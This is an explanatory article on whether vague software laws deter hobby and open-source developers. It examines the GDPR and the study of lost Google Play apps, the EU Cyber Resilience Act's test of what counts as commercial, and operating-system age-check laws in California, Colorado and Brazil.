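The GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, governs how people and organizations handle information about other people. It has no list of covered software and no licensing office like the one that ran American encryption controls. A volunteer whose app receives data from its users faces many of the same legal questions as a bank, usually without a lawyer. Some developers say they withdrew software because they found the law unclear, but the best-known study of lost apps cannot distinguish these developers from those who left because of costs or falling advertising revenue, or those whose apps Google removed.

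### What a hobby developer has to work out

Suppose a developer in Ohio gives away a hiking app. When it crashes, it sends her a log containing the phone model, the time, the line of code that failed and a random number that identifies the installation. Her server also records the phone's IP address, the number used to route internet traffic to it.

She first has to decide whether the log contains personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It may, even though she doesn't know any user's name. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing IP address is personal data for a website operator that has a legal and reasonably likely way to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. Whether a hobbyist in Ohio has such a way is debatable. In *The whos, whats, and whys of issues related to personal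 data*, a study of software projects, Hennig, Schulte and colleagues (2025) chose not to define the term in advance because they found no conclusive definition and many grey areas.

If the log is personal data, she is probably its controller, the person who decides why and how to use it. A company that stores the logs on her instructions is a processor, and she needs a contract with it. If she only published the code and the app sent her nothing, she would be neither a controller nor a processor, because the GDPR regulates handling personal data, not writing software.

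The household exemption covers "purely personal or household" activity, and being unpaid is not enough to qualify. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that a similar exemption in an earlier law did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had posted details about her colleagues on a public web page. Collecting logs from thousands of strangers probably falls outside the exemption too.

A controller also needs a legal ground for using the data. The developer could ask for consent or rely on her "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, she must have a proper purpose, need the data for it, and judge that her users' interests do not outweigh her own. Fixing crashes is a proper purpose, but she may not need the installation number. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent before an app reads information from a phone, unless the app strictly needs that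 information to provide what the user asked for.

The GDPR applies to anyone outside the EU who offers goods or services to people in it, even free of charge, or monitors their behavior there. It does not cover a developer merely because people in the EU happen to find her app, but a German translation or a guide to Alpine trails would suggest that she is offering the app to them.

The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so for a hobbyist it is €20 million. Under the regulation's preamble, authorities may reprimand an individual instead of imposing a fine that would be a disproportionate burden, but a developer who has read only about the maximum won't know that.

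Even with authoritative answers to all these questions, the developer would still have to write a privacy notice and handle deletion requests. She could avoid much of that work by not collecting the installation number and IP addresses, but she would then struggle to tell whether fifty crashes came from one phone or fifty. The legislature wanted people to collect less data, so it may have intended this deterrent effect. It would be a chilling effect, however, if she gave up lawful crash reporting altogether because she could not tell what the law allowed.

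### The fall in apps on Google Play

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million Android apps on Google Play between July 2016 and October 2019. Since no complete catalogue existed, they started with a partial list, added the "similar apps" Google suggested for each, and repeated this until they found only newly released apps. They then checked every app once a quarter.

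About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until the autumn of 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. There were 2.8 million apps available in late 2017, and by the end of 2018 that number had fallen by almost a million, or about 32%.

New apps were harder to count because the researchers often discovered them months after release, which made recent quarters look emptier than they were. They therefore compared apps released before and after the GDPR at the same age:

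ln(apps released in quarter *v* and seen by quarter *t*) = age effect + β·(1 if *v* is after the GDPR) + error

They estimated β at −0.639. Since e^(−0.639) is about 0.528, the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

| Apps released after the GDPR | Change from earlier releases |
|---|---|
| All new apps | −47.2% |
| Apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| Apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
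| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly law would mainly keep out apps that were going to fail. But the number of successful apps fell almost as sharply as the number of apps overall, which suggests that developers had little ability to predict success.

To estimate what users lost, Janßen and colleagues assumed that the value person *i* gets from app *j* is

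u = δⱼ + ζᵢ + (1 − σ)·εᵢⱼ

Here δⱼ is the app's average appeal, ζᵢ is the person's taste for apps in general, and εᵢⱼ is her taste for this one. The number σ measures how easily one app replaces another, from 0 for no special similarity to 1 for perfect substitutes. They estimated it at 0.361. Consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, is then proportional to

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δⱼ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

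The researchers deleted a random 47.2% of the apps available in spring 2017 and recalculated the surplus, repeating this 500 times. On average, the surplus fell by 32%, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter. The loss is roughly a third because random deletion leaves about 0.528 of the sum in the formula, and 0.528 raised to the power 0.639 is about 0.665.

This long-run figure applies only once smaller generations of new apps have replaced all the old ones, and it leaves out any value users place on better privacy. If apps are closer substitutes, with σ at 0.75, the loss is about 13%. If developers can foresee success even slightly, the deleted apps should be somewhat worse than average. A correlation of just 0.12 between predicted and actual quality matches the smaller fall in successful apps and reduces the loss to 17.5%, an estimate that fits more of the paper's evidence than the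 headline figure does.

As of November 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research listed no journal version of Janßen and colleagues' working paper. Kesler's website still listed it as a working paper in January.

### Google's clean-up

Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), replied in *Response* the month the paper appeared. They argued that the paper had no control group and left out an important variable, the apps that Google itself removed. They pointed to daily counts showing that 116,654 apps vanished on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Another half a million disappeared by the end of April. The count then held steady until May 19, when it began falling by a further 750,000 or so over five months. About 45% of the decline therefore came before the pause. Developers acting independently seem unlikely to have withdrawn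 more than 100,000 apps on the same day in March, so a bulk removal by Google is more likely.

It is less certain which Google policy was responsible. Kollnig and Binns suggest a rule, announced in December 2017, that required apps to support recent versions of Android. But Google applied it to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from November, and exempted existing apps that nobody was updating. It might have discouraged new releases late in the year, but it does not explain the losses in March. Kollnig and Binns also suggest better detection of copied apps and a purge of apps that lacked a privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues had dismissed the purge as an explanation because its deadline was in March 2017. Kollnig and Binns think Google carried it out a year later, but they infer this from the app counts because Google hasn't published a record of its removals.

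A purge would also weaken some of the evidence that the GDPR was the cause. Janßen and colleagues found that 29.7% of apps requesting sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. Departing apps had also received fewer updates. If Google removed neglected apps and apps that collected data without a privacy policy, that would have produced both patterns.

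Janßen and colleagues looked for a control group. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries culturally or linguistically distant from the EU, including Japan and India, the figure was between 37.7% and 50%. They concluded that the GDPR had affected the whole world, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would have produced the same pattern. According to Kollnig and Binns, Europe supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so a developer outside Europe who feared the GDPR could have withdrawn from EU countries and kept most of her income. Yet Janßen and colleagues found that apps missing from the German store were missing elsewhere too.

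Researchers studying websites have had an easier time because they can observe the same site from different places. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) uses American visitors to non-EU sites as its control group. Relative to that group, the number of trackers fell by about 2.9 for EU visitors to EU sites and by 1.9 for EU visitors to non-EU sites. Some sites in the control group may have followed the GDPR voluntarily, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about its own control group.

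Joel Waldfogel, one of the paper's four authors, accepted in a June 2022 podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, that Google had cleared out some apps. He said the loss of existing apps mattered little anyway because hardly anyone used them, and he based his argument on the fall in new apps.

That finding holds up better against the reply, because releases also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. Kollnig and Binns answer that Apple's total number of apps fell by only about a tenth after the GDPR, continuing an earlier decline. This does not rule out a halving of new releases, since the total can stay level if fewer apps leave the store too. However, Apple had its own reasons for having fewer new apps, including a policy, begun in 2017, of rejecting many apps built from commercial templates. Releases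 on both stores also started falling before the GDPR took effect, which could mean that developers were preparing for the law or that something else was discouraging them.

The large drop in new apps is well documented, and the GDPR plausibly contributed to it, but the paper does not establish how much of the 47.2% drop the law caused. The welfare estimate depends on that share. By the paper's calculation, losing one-third of apps instead of nearly half would reduce the surplus by about a fifth.

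### Doubt, compliance costs and lost advertising

Even if the GDPR caused the whole drop, the study could not show how much came from unclear wording. In its model, a developer releases an app if the revenue she expects is greater than the cost of making it. The law raises that cost from C₀ to C₁ and lowers revenue by Δ, so she goes ahead only if

r − Δ > C₁

Lost advertising revenue belongs in Δ. The price of building a deletion feature belongs in C₁, as do a lawyer's fee and the fear of a fine for misreading the law. An app with an expected revenue of 12 and a cost of 10 disappears if any one of these comes to 3, and the app count is the same whichever one caused it.

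The paper's October 2019 survey of about 650 German app developers is more informative about motives. Some 39% were hobbyists. Asked about the challenges of the GDPR, 86% named administrative burdens, 47.5% additional costs and 36.9% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. The last figure does not measure unclear wording, because developers who had never read the law would lack that knowledge even if the wording were clear. About 38% of those who earned money from apps said advertising had become less important to their revenue.

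According to the paper's main text, one in seven developers had removed an app. According to its appendix, these removals were temporary, and 6.5% had deleted an app completely. A further 8.6% had decided not to launch an app they had prepared. One respondent reported removing several small apps to reduce risk and "because of the uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". This is direct testimony that uncertainty contributed to a developer's decision to remove apps, which is the second grade of evidence. The survey does not show how many others had the same reason.

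### Changes to open-source projects

Many volunteers who write open-source software earn no advertising revenue, so losing it cannot explain the GDPR's effect on them. Franke, Brantly and colleagues (2024) surveyed 56 open-source developers for *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*, recruiting 42 of them through Twitter and Reddit. Forty-one respondents said that implementing the GDPR had affected how they worked.

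Ten respondents named vague requirements as the greatest difficulty. They were unsure how long they could keep data and what counted as personally identifiable information. Eleven named the handling of data itself, such as deleting a person's records on request without spoiling results already calculated from them. This can be hard even when the duty is clear. Another respondent struggled with "knowing when interacting with EU citizens". The GDPR protects people in the EU regardless of nationality, so part of that difficulty came from misreading the law. Franke and colleagues' summary of the law contains the same error.

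One participant's answers nearly match what economic models of unclear standards predict. This developer complained of unclear rules on data retention and personal information, said that legal advice would be extremely expensive for a global open-source project, and reported that people removed useful but risky features to be safer. Another respondent had a legal team, but it struggled to interpret the law, and the developers had to change their design many times.

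Franke and colleagues also collected 15,731 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, that mentioned the GDPR, and compared them with an equal number that did not. The GDPR changes typically added 57 lines instead of 19 and touched four files instead of two. The additions included cookie banners and licence terms. The median GDPR request stayed open for 418 days, against less than two for the others. The researchers classed this difference as small. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen GDPR request stayed open longer than a randomly chosen other request only about 57% of the time. Their software for detecting emotion found no more negativity in the GDPR discussions than in the others.

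Adding a consent screen takes more work than correcting a typing error, so a bigger change to the code does not mean that its author was confused or afraid. Some of this work also helped others meet their obligations, because companies that build open-source components into their products may ask for features that help them comply.

Other studies suggest that many projects adapted. Hennig and colleagues examined 652 GitHub discussions about data protection and found that reports rose sharply when the GDPR took effect, and that developers resolved most requests without opposition. *Evolution of repositories and privacy laws* (2025) found 36,807 distinct code changes that mentioned privacy laws, most of them made in the year the relevant law took effect.

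But these studies show how surviving projects changed and provide little evidence of how many closed. Hennig and colleagues included only projects with at least ten contributors and 100 code changes after June 2018, which excludes both lone developers and anyone who quit when the GDPR took effect. *Evolution of repositories and privacy laws* dropped more than 300 projects because they were no longer available when the researchers went back for details.

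### Sites that blocked European visitors

Some foreign sites avoided the questions by geoblocking. Franke and colleagues say that hundreds of websites blocked all European users when the GDPR took effect. One of their respondents said that more than 1,000 news sites "in the European Union" had gone dark. This looks like a garbled version of an August 2018 report by Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, that readers in Europe could not open over 1,000 American news sites.

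Some blocks lasted much longer than others. Instapaper, a service for saving articles to read later, shut out European users on May 24, 2018, and readmitted them on August 7, after making its changes for the GDPR. Some American local newspapers were still blocking Europe years later.

A website's long-running block on European visitors is weak evidence that its owner was unsure about the law. A newspaper company can afford a lawyer, and advertising trackers on its site may well count as monitoring Europeans, so it may have understood the law correctly and decided that a few European readers were not worth the expense. The case for over-compliance is stronger for a small American blog that has no trackers and isn't aimed at Europeans, because a site does not fall under the GDPR just because people in Europe can read it.

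### A definition that keeps moving

The Court of Justice has gradually made the meaning of personal data depend on who holds the information. It moved toward this view in *Breyer* in 2016. In a 2023 case about the truck maker Scania, it treated a vehicle's identification number as personal data for anyone who could reasonably link it to a person.

The most important recent ruling, on September 4, 2025, concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with names replaced by code numbers. This is pseudonymisation, which hides people's identities from anyone who lacks the key. The Court held that such data are not automatically personal for every recipient, because a recipient may have no reasonable way to identify anyone. But the agency still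 had the key, and its duty to disclose who would receive the data depended on whether the agency itself could identify people when it collected their comments.

If the Ohio developer removes the IP addresses from her logs and sends the rest to a volunteer who helps fix bugs, the logs may therefore be personal data for her but not for him. This rule is narrower than one that treats every such log as personal data, and it may spare the volunteer some duties. But it is harder to apply and to predict, because each of them has to assess whether they could identify the people in the logs, and the answer can change as new data or tools appear.

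The European Commission tried to write this approach into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) dates to November 2025. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. The EU's member states disagreed. They settled their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports that the new wording would clarify the term "pseudonymisation".

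The member states' position was a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament and did not change the law. If their version prevails, the developer will still have to work out from the Court's rulings whether her crash logs are personal data, though she may get clearer instructions for disguising them before sharing them.

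## Who counts as "commercial" under the EU Cyber Resilience Act?

The GDPR doesn't cover a developer who only publishes code, but the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates the supply of software and connected devices, so it can cover a developer who merely offers a program for download. Whether the CRA applies depends mostly on whether she supplies the program commercially. EU legislators rewrote their explanation of "commercial" between the first proposal in September 2022 and the final law in October 2024, and the European Commission published its own interpretation in July 2026.

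### What a manufacturer must do

The Act's heaviest duties fall on manufacturers. A manufacturer is a person or organization that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. It must assess the product's security risks, meet a list of essential security requirements, write technical documentation, and have the product checked against the requirements in a conformity assessment, which most manufacturers can do themselves. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the product complies and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

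Other duties continue after release. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner, and must keep testing the product throughout that period. A manufacturer must take reasonable care when choosing someone else's open-source component to build into its product. If it finds a flaw in the component, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it writes.

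Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for an incident. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software*, the maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

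A person who earns a few hundred euros a year from a program could easily spend more than that on compliance. So for many small projects, the only question about the Act that matters is whether the developer counts as a manufacturer.

### From the 2022 proposal to the 2024 law

The European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) covered products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone paid for them. That makes sense for a free app full of advertising, but it leaves volunteers unsure whether their software is covered. Only recital 10, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law, dealt with open source. It excluded open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, then listed what "might" make an activity commercial. The list included charging for technical help, which could affect a volunteer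 who charged for a single day's work. It didn't mention donations, but because it was open-ended, a volunteer who accepted them could not be sure that she was exempt.

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) kept the basic test in the articles and changed most of what surrounded it.

| Subject | 2022 proposal | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Supply that the law covers | Supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free (Article 3) | The same test (Article 3(22)) |
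| Manufacturer | Anyone who markets a product under their own name, for payment or free (Article 3) | The same, with "monetisation" added (Article 3(13)) |
| Open-source software | Described in recital 10 | Defined as openly shared code under a free licence (Article 3(48)) |
| Paid technical support | A possible sign of commercial activity | A sign only if the price does more than recover actual costs (recital 15) |
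| Donations | Not mentioned | A sign if they exceed costs, but not if the recipient has no intention of making a profit (recital 15) |
| Open-source software that its maker does not monetise | No separate statement | Not commercial (recital 18) |
| People who contribute code | Not mentioned | Outside the law unless the project is under their responsibility (recital 18) |
| Sites that host other people's code | Not mentioned | Hosting alone does not count as supply (recital 20) |
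| Organizations that support open-source projects | No separate category | Stewards, with lighter duties and no fines (Articles 3(14), 24 and 64(10)) |

In July 2023 the European Parliament's industry committee adopted a draft that would generally have treated a project as commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and they or their employers controlled which changes went into the code. That could have covered a project that nobody sold. Under recital 18 of the final law, how a project was developed and who paid for the work don't affect whether it counts as commercial.

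GitHub's *Position Paper Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) asked legislators to make the open-source exemption more certain by moving it into Article 2, which sets the law's scope, but they left it in the recitals, which are part of the preamble. Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer, complains in ds9a.nl's *EU CRA* that almost everything the Act has on open source is in the preamble. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1998 that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. That ruling is a limited threat to volunteers, because the articles never define "commercial activity" and the recitals explain the term without contradicting them. But a volunteer who reads only the articles will learn that free software can be commercial and will miss the passage that excludes hers.

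In October 2025, a year after the Act was adopted, two readers of the Linux news site LWN disagreed about when it applies, and both had a point. One wrote that it applies as soon as a program carries a 50-cent price tag. The other, pizza (2025), replied in *Sidebar on the CRA, which was mentioned* by quoting the definition in Article 3, under which a program can be commercial even when nobody is charged for it.

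### Warnings and withdrawals

Open-source organizations began objecting within weeks of the proposal. The Internet Society's *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (October 2022) warned that the law might class even software written to learn or experiment as "critical", which in some cases would have required an outside assessment.

The Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python programming language, made the most specific prediction of withdrawal in April 2023. FOSSlife's *Potential Impacts of Cyber Resilience Act on Open Source Projects* reproduces the statement, in which the foundation's director, Deb Nicholson, wrote that it might be financially liable for any product containing Python code, although it had never earned anything from those products. She added that the potential costs would make it impossible in practice to keep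 providing Python and its package index to Europeans. The foundation asked for an exemption for public software repositories "offered as a public good", according to its *EU’s Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024).

OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank, welcomed the aim of recital 10 in its submission *The CRA and Open Source Software*, but identified three problems with the recital. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, supported the submission. In April 2023, Eclipse and about a dozen other groups published an open letter predicting a "chilling effect" on open-source development if the proposal became law unchanged.

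The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doubted that any test of commerciality could work. Its *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* argues that a test designed around one way of developing software will have unintended effects on others. It adds that even large foundations employ nobody to check that code complies with the law, and that they would have to create a new department without any sales to pay for it.

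The digital-rights network EDRi went further and wrote that a project would lose the exemption as soon as it accepted any donation or earned any money from support. That was a fair reading of what recital 10 said about support, but the recital did not mention donations, and EDRi assumed they would count as commercial. Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit that writes internet software, worried that volunteers who began to earn some income would suddenly face compliance work they could not afford. Clearer wording would not have answered his objection, which is about cost.

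Debian's developers voted in December 2023 to publish a statement on the Act, a few weeks after negotiators reached a political agreement on it. They said that Debian could not tell which of its software was commercial, because it does not track who employs its contributors or who finances the projects it distributes. They also predicted that having to get legal advice before giving software away would discourage many developers, especially those with no organization behind them.

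All of these were predictions by people trying to change a bill, the first and weakest grade of evidence on the scale used for the earlier laws. None of the organizations has withdrawn from Europe. The Python Software Foundation still provides Python there, and Eclipse now helps others comply. The day before reporting duties began, Eclipse announced that it had released free tools for listing a product's components and preparing the paperwork (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare*).

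This does not prove the warnings wrong. Nicholson was describing a draft that legislators later rewrote, and most duties in the final version do not apply for another year. In berthub.eu's *EU CRA*, Hubert, who is relaxed about the final text, calls the earlier worries justified. The rewrite also suggests that the draft was unclear, since legislators would have had little reason to spell out so many cases if recital 10 had plainly excluded volunteers. Some individuals may also have given up a project, or a plan to charge for one, without telling anyone.

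### Open-source stewards

The Act created the category of open-source steward for organizations behind software that thousands of companies depend on but nobody sells. Under the definition reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, a steward is "a legal person, other than a manufacturer" that gives sustained, systematic support to particular open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures that they remain viable. Legal persons include companies, foundations and registered associations but not human beings, so an individual maintainer cannot be a steward. ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), an Eclipse-backed set of answers for developers, gives the same reading but says the working group was still checking it with the Commission.

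Stewards must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). They must also cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act. Their reporting duties depend on the support they give. Under the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, an organization that only manages a project's brand, events or donations need not report anything. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents that affect the product's security. If it also supplies engineers, it must report actively exploited vulnerabilities it learns about.

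Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open source, but they can order it to correct the breach. A foundation that misjudges how detailed its security policy should be therefore risks an order to improve it, not a ruinous fine. This removes most of the reason to over-comply, but the lack of fines also gives a careless foundation less reason to improve before an authority notices.

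A volunteer can move into this category by accident. If she sets up a small association to receive her project's donations, she has created a legal person, which may be a steward if it publishes and sustains software that companies use. Other communities may need to form an organization on purpose. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen, writing for a security group in the Perl programming community, asked the Commission to allow for a body that the maintainers own and that takes on the steward's duties for them.

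The definition of a steward also differs between languages. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the English text excludes "a manufacturer", which suggests that a company selling one product cannot be the steward of another. The French text excludes "le fabricant" (*the* manufacturer), which seems to rule out only being both for the same product. All 24 language versions have equal legal force. The Commission's guidance is more permissive than either, because it lets a company be the manufacturer of a program's paid edition and the steward of its free edition. Fermigier welcomes this result but notes that it rests on a document the Commission can revise.

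### The Commission's guidance, applied to one library

The European Commission published draft guidance on March 3, 2026, and the final version, numbered C(2026) 5252, on July 27. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance's flowcharts and 67 practical examples, and names very small businesses as a main audience. Suppose a developer in Lisbon maintains a library for reading calendar files and wants to know whether she counts as "commercial" under the Act.

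Suppose a developer gives her library away under an open-source licence, and three companies build it into their products. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) has a nearly identical example, in which the developer has no obligations and the companies have to take care when they choose and use her code. Orrick reports that free open-source software is generally outside the Act in the final version of the guidance too. But if her library came with an app that forced people to hand over personal data for advertising, the app would be commercial even if nobody paid for it. And if she showed the source code only to a chosen group, the Act would not treat the library as open source, whatever its licence.

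Next she adds a donation button. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed the software's costs as a sign of commercial activity. Under the Commission's draft guidance, however, a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit even if the money exceeds those costs, and the draft also allows for the developer's reasonable living expenses. Her activity would count as commercial if she gave security updates only to donors, because the donation would then work as a price. Before the guidance, the ORC WG had included a limit on total donations among its conditions for staying outside the Act, so a cautious developer who followed its draft might have turned money away unnecessarily.

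A company then offers to pay her for help with installing the library. If anyone can download the library freely and support is an optional extra, selling support does not make the library commercial. Selling the two together is harder to classify. Under one paragraph of the draft, a version that people can get only by paying, with technical assistance included, is commercial. Under the next, an individual may bundle support with access as long as the price only covers her actual costs, which again include living expenses. A developer who charges €40 a year for a supported version and barely covers her rent could fall under both.

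If she sells an edition with extra features, she clearly becomes the manufacturer of that edition, with the full set of duties. The free edition stays outside the Act because she is an individual, whereas a company in her position would be its steward. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so she is a manufacturer even if the paid edition earns only €300 a year, although small firms may use simpler paperwork. Aertsen described this barrier. If the developer drops the paid edition because of it, she is responding to the cost of a clear duty.

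In the last case, the library's most active contributor is a programmer who works on it during office hours. Neither he nor his employer is responsible for it, because neither publishes it or controls its releases. This is true even if he has permission to change the code directly. It is less certain if he becomes the maintainer and still works on company time. The employer is probably the library's steward if it sustains the library and publishes it under its own name. If the programmer publishes it under his own name, he is an individual with a free project. Debian's complaint about not knowing who employs whom still has some force in cases like this, though much less than under Parliament's 2023 text.

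The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also warns that each case needs its own assessment. But Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) predicts that enforcement authorities will look to the guidance, so officials are unlikely to disagree with an individual who follows one of its examples. She has more reason for caution where the Commission has interpreted the text loosely in her favor, as it has with donations.

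The Commission's July 2026 guidance is unusually useful for measuring chilling effects because it clarified the law without changing it. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) says the guidance "changes no obligation and no date". If donation buttons or paid support became more common among small European projects soon afterwards, but not among similar projects with no European users, doubt about the law had probably been discouraging them. The effect may be small, however, because few developers would have changed their plans so long before December 2027, and many had not heard of the Act.

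### How many developers know about the Act

In a Linux Foundation survey published in March 2025, 62% of people working with open source said they were not familiar, or only slightly familiar, with the CRA. The following year the foundation's security arm, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reported a figure of 66%. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, describes the 66% as practitioners "unready and unaware" of the compliance deadline, but the headline calls them unaware of the Act itself.

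The four-point difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures does not show that knowledge of the Act declined, because the 2025 figure measured familiarity and the 2026 one, as reported, combines awareness with readiness. A programmer who knows the Act well may still forget the date or have done nothing to prepare. The 66% is also not the share of open-source developers who are about to break the law, since most individuals with free projects have no duties under it and so have nothing to prepare for.

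Low awareness also suggests that the Act has not frightened large numbers of hobbyists. They are more likely to underestimate its reach. Somebody who sells a €5 program in her spare time may not know that she will soon count as a manufacturer under the Act.

Even some people who follow the subject describe the Act too broadly. The abstract of MRMCD's *The CRA* (2026), a talk at a German hacker conference, opens by stating that the law puts free and open-source projects "legally on the hook". It later mentions stewards, who do have duties, but the maintainer of an unpaid library might not read past the first sentence. The talk took place on September 11, the day reporting duties began.

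Other developers think the remaining fear is overblown. Hubert stresses on berthub.eu that a regulator must first establish that an activity is commercial, and that the final text does not count open-source software as commercial if its maker does not monetise it. The 2024 RIPE 89 talk *Commercial Definition of FOSS in CRA* has a slide saying the Act "used to be terrifying". Fermigier, writing two days after the reporting duties took effect, agrees that the 2024 text and the guidance spare individual contributors and projects that earn no money. They are right about hobby libraries, but their reassurance is weaker for developers who charge something, the group Aertsen was worried about.

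### Since reporting began

The first duties took effect before the reporting system was complete. Manufacturers must file their reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Fermigier, it opened with no way to send reports automatically, so people have to type them into about twenty fields and cannot attach files. The 24-hour deadline runs from when a manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform does not record that moment, so manufacturers must keep their own proof. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Authorities cannot fine very small and small businesses for missing the 24-hour deadline.

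The Act leaves a larger gap over how much security is enough. It requires cybersecurity "appropriate" to the risks, which is a standard in the legal sense. The EU intends to make this more precise through harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications. A manufacturer that follows one can presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. By mid-September 2026 the EU had not listed any in its Official Journal, so nobody could yet rely on that presumption. The guide *Cyber Resilience Act*, by the software vendor noze, gives October 30, 2027, as the date for a further batch, six weeks before the Act's main duties apply. A developer who sells a paid edition may therefore be sure that the Act covers her and still have only a few weeks to find out exactly what it requires.

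The Act will also affect developers it doesn't cover. From December 2027, manufacturers must look into the open-source components they use, and some will probably send maintainers questionnaires about their security practices. The developer in Lisbon has no legal duty to answer. The Act provides for voluntary programmes in which open-source projects could show that their software is secure, and these might spare maintainers from answering each company separately. Fermigier reports that no such programme exists yet and that nobody has settled who will pay maintainers for the extra work.

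## Why did volunteer operating systems block users over age-check laws?

The open-source groups that warned about the Cyber Resilience Act have stayed in Europe, but in March 2026 two volunteer-run operating systems blocked users in Brazil in response to a law on children's online safety that took effect there on March 17. California had passed a related law in October 2025, and Colorado was considering one. All three measures give the operating system, the software that runs a computer and its programs, a role in establishing the user's age. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the best-known operating systems, but volunteers also publish distributions, which are ready-to-install systems assembled largely from free software.

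### What the laws require of an operating system

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025), an operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account, but nobody has to check the answer. The system must then tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a careless mistake affecting 100 children could cost up to $250,000.

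These duties fall on the "operating system provider". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), the original definition covered any individual or organization that "develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software" of a phone, computer or other general-purpose device. Volunteers who make a distribution develop such software and license it to the public. The definition did not require a provider to sell the system, earn money from it or have a minimum number of users.

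The law's final definition was broad rather than vague, and volunteers who thought it covered them had probably read it correctly. People who had only followed the news might have expected a narrower law, since Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025) described it as applying to app stores and smartphone operating systems such as Google's and Apple's. The volunteers had more reason to wonder who would be legally responsible for a system with hundreds of contributors, and what to do if the system had no account setup.

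Colorado's Senate Bill 26-051 would also require operating systems to send apps a user's age group. The state Senate passed it 28 to 7 on March 3, 2026, according to It's FOSS's *MidnightBSD Bans Users in Brazil and California, Warns More Regions Could Follow*.

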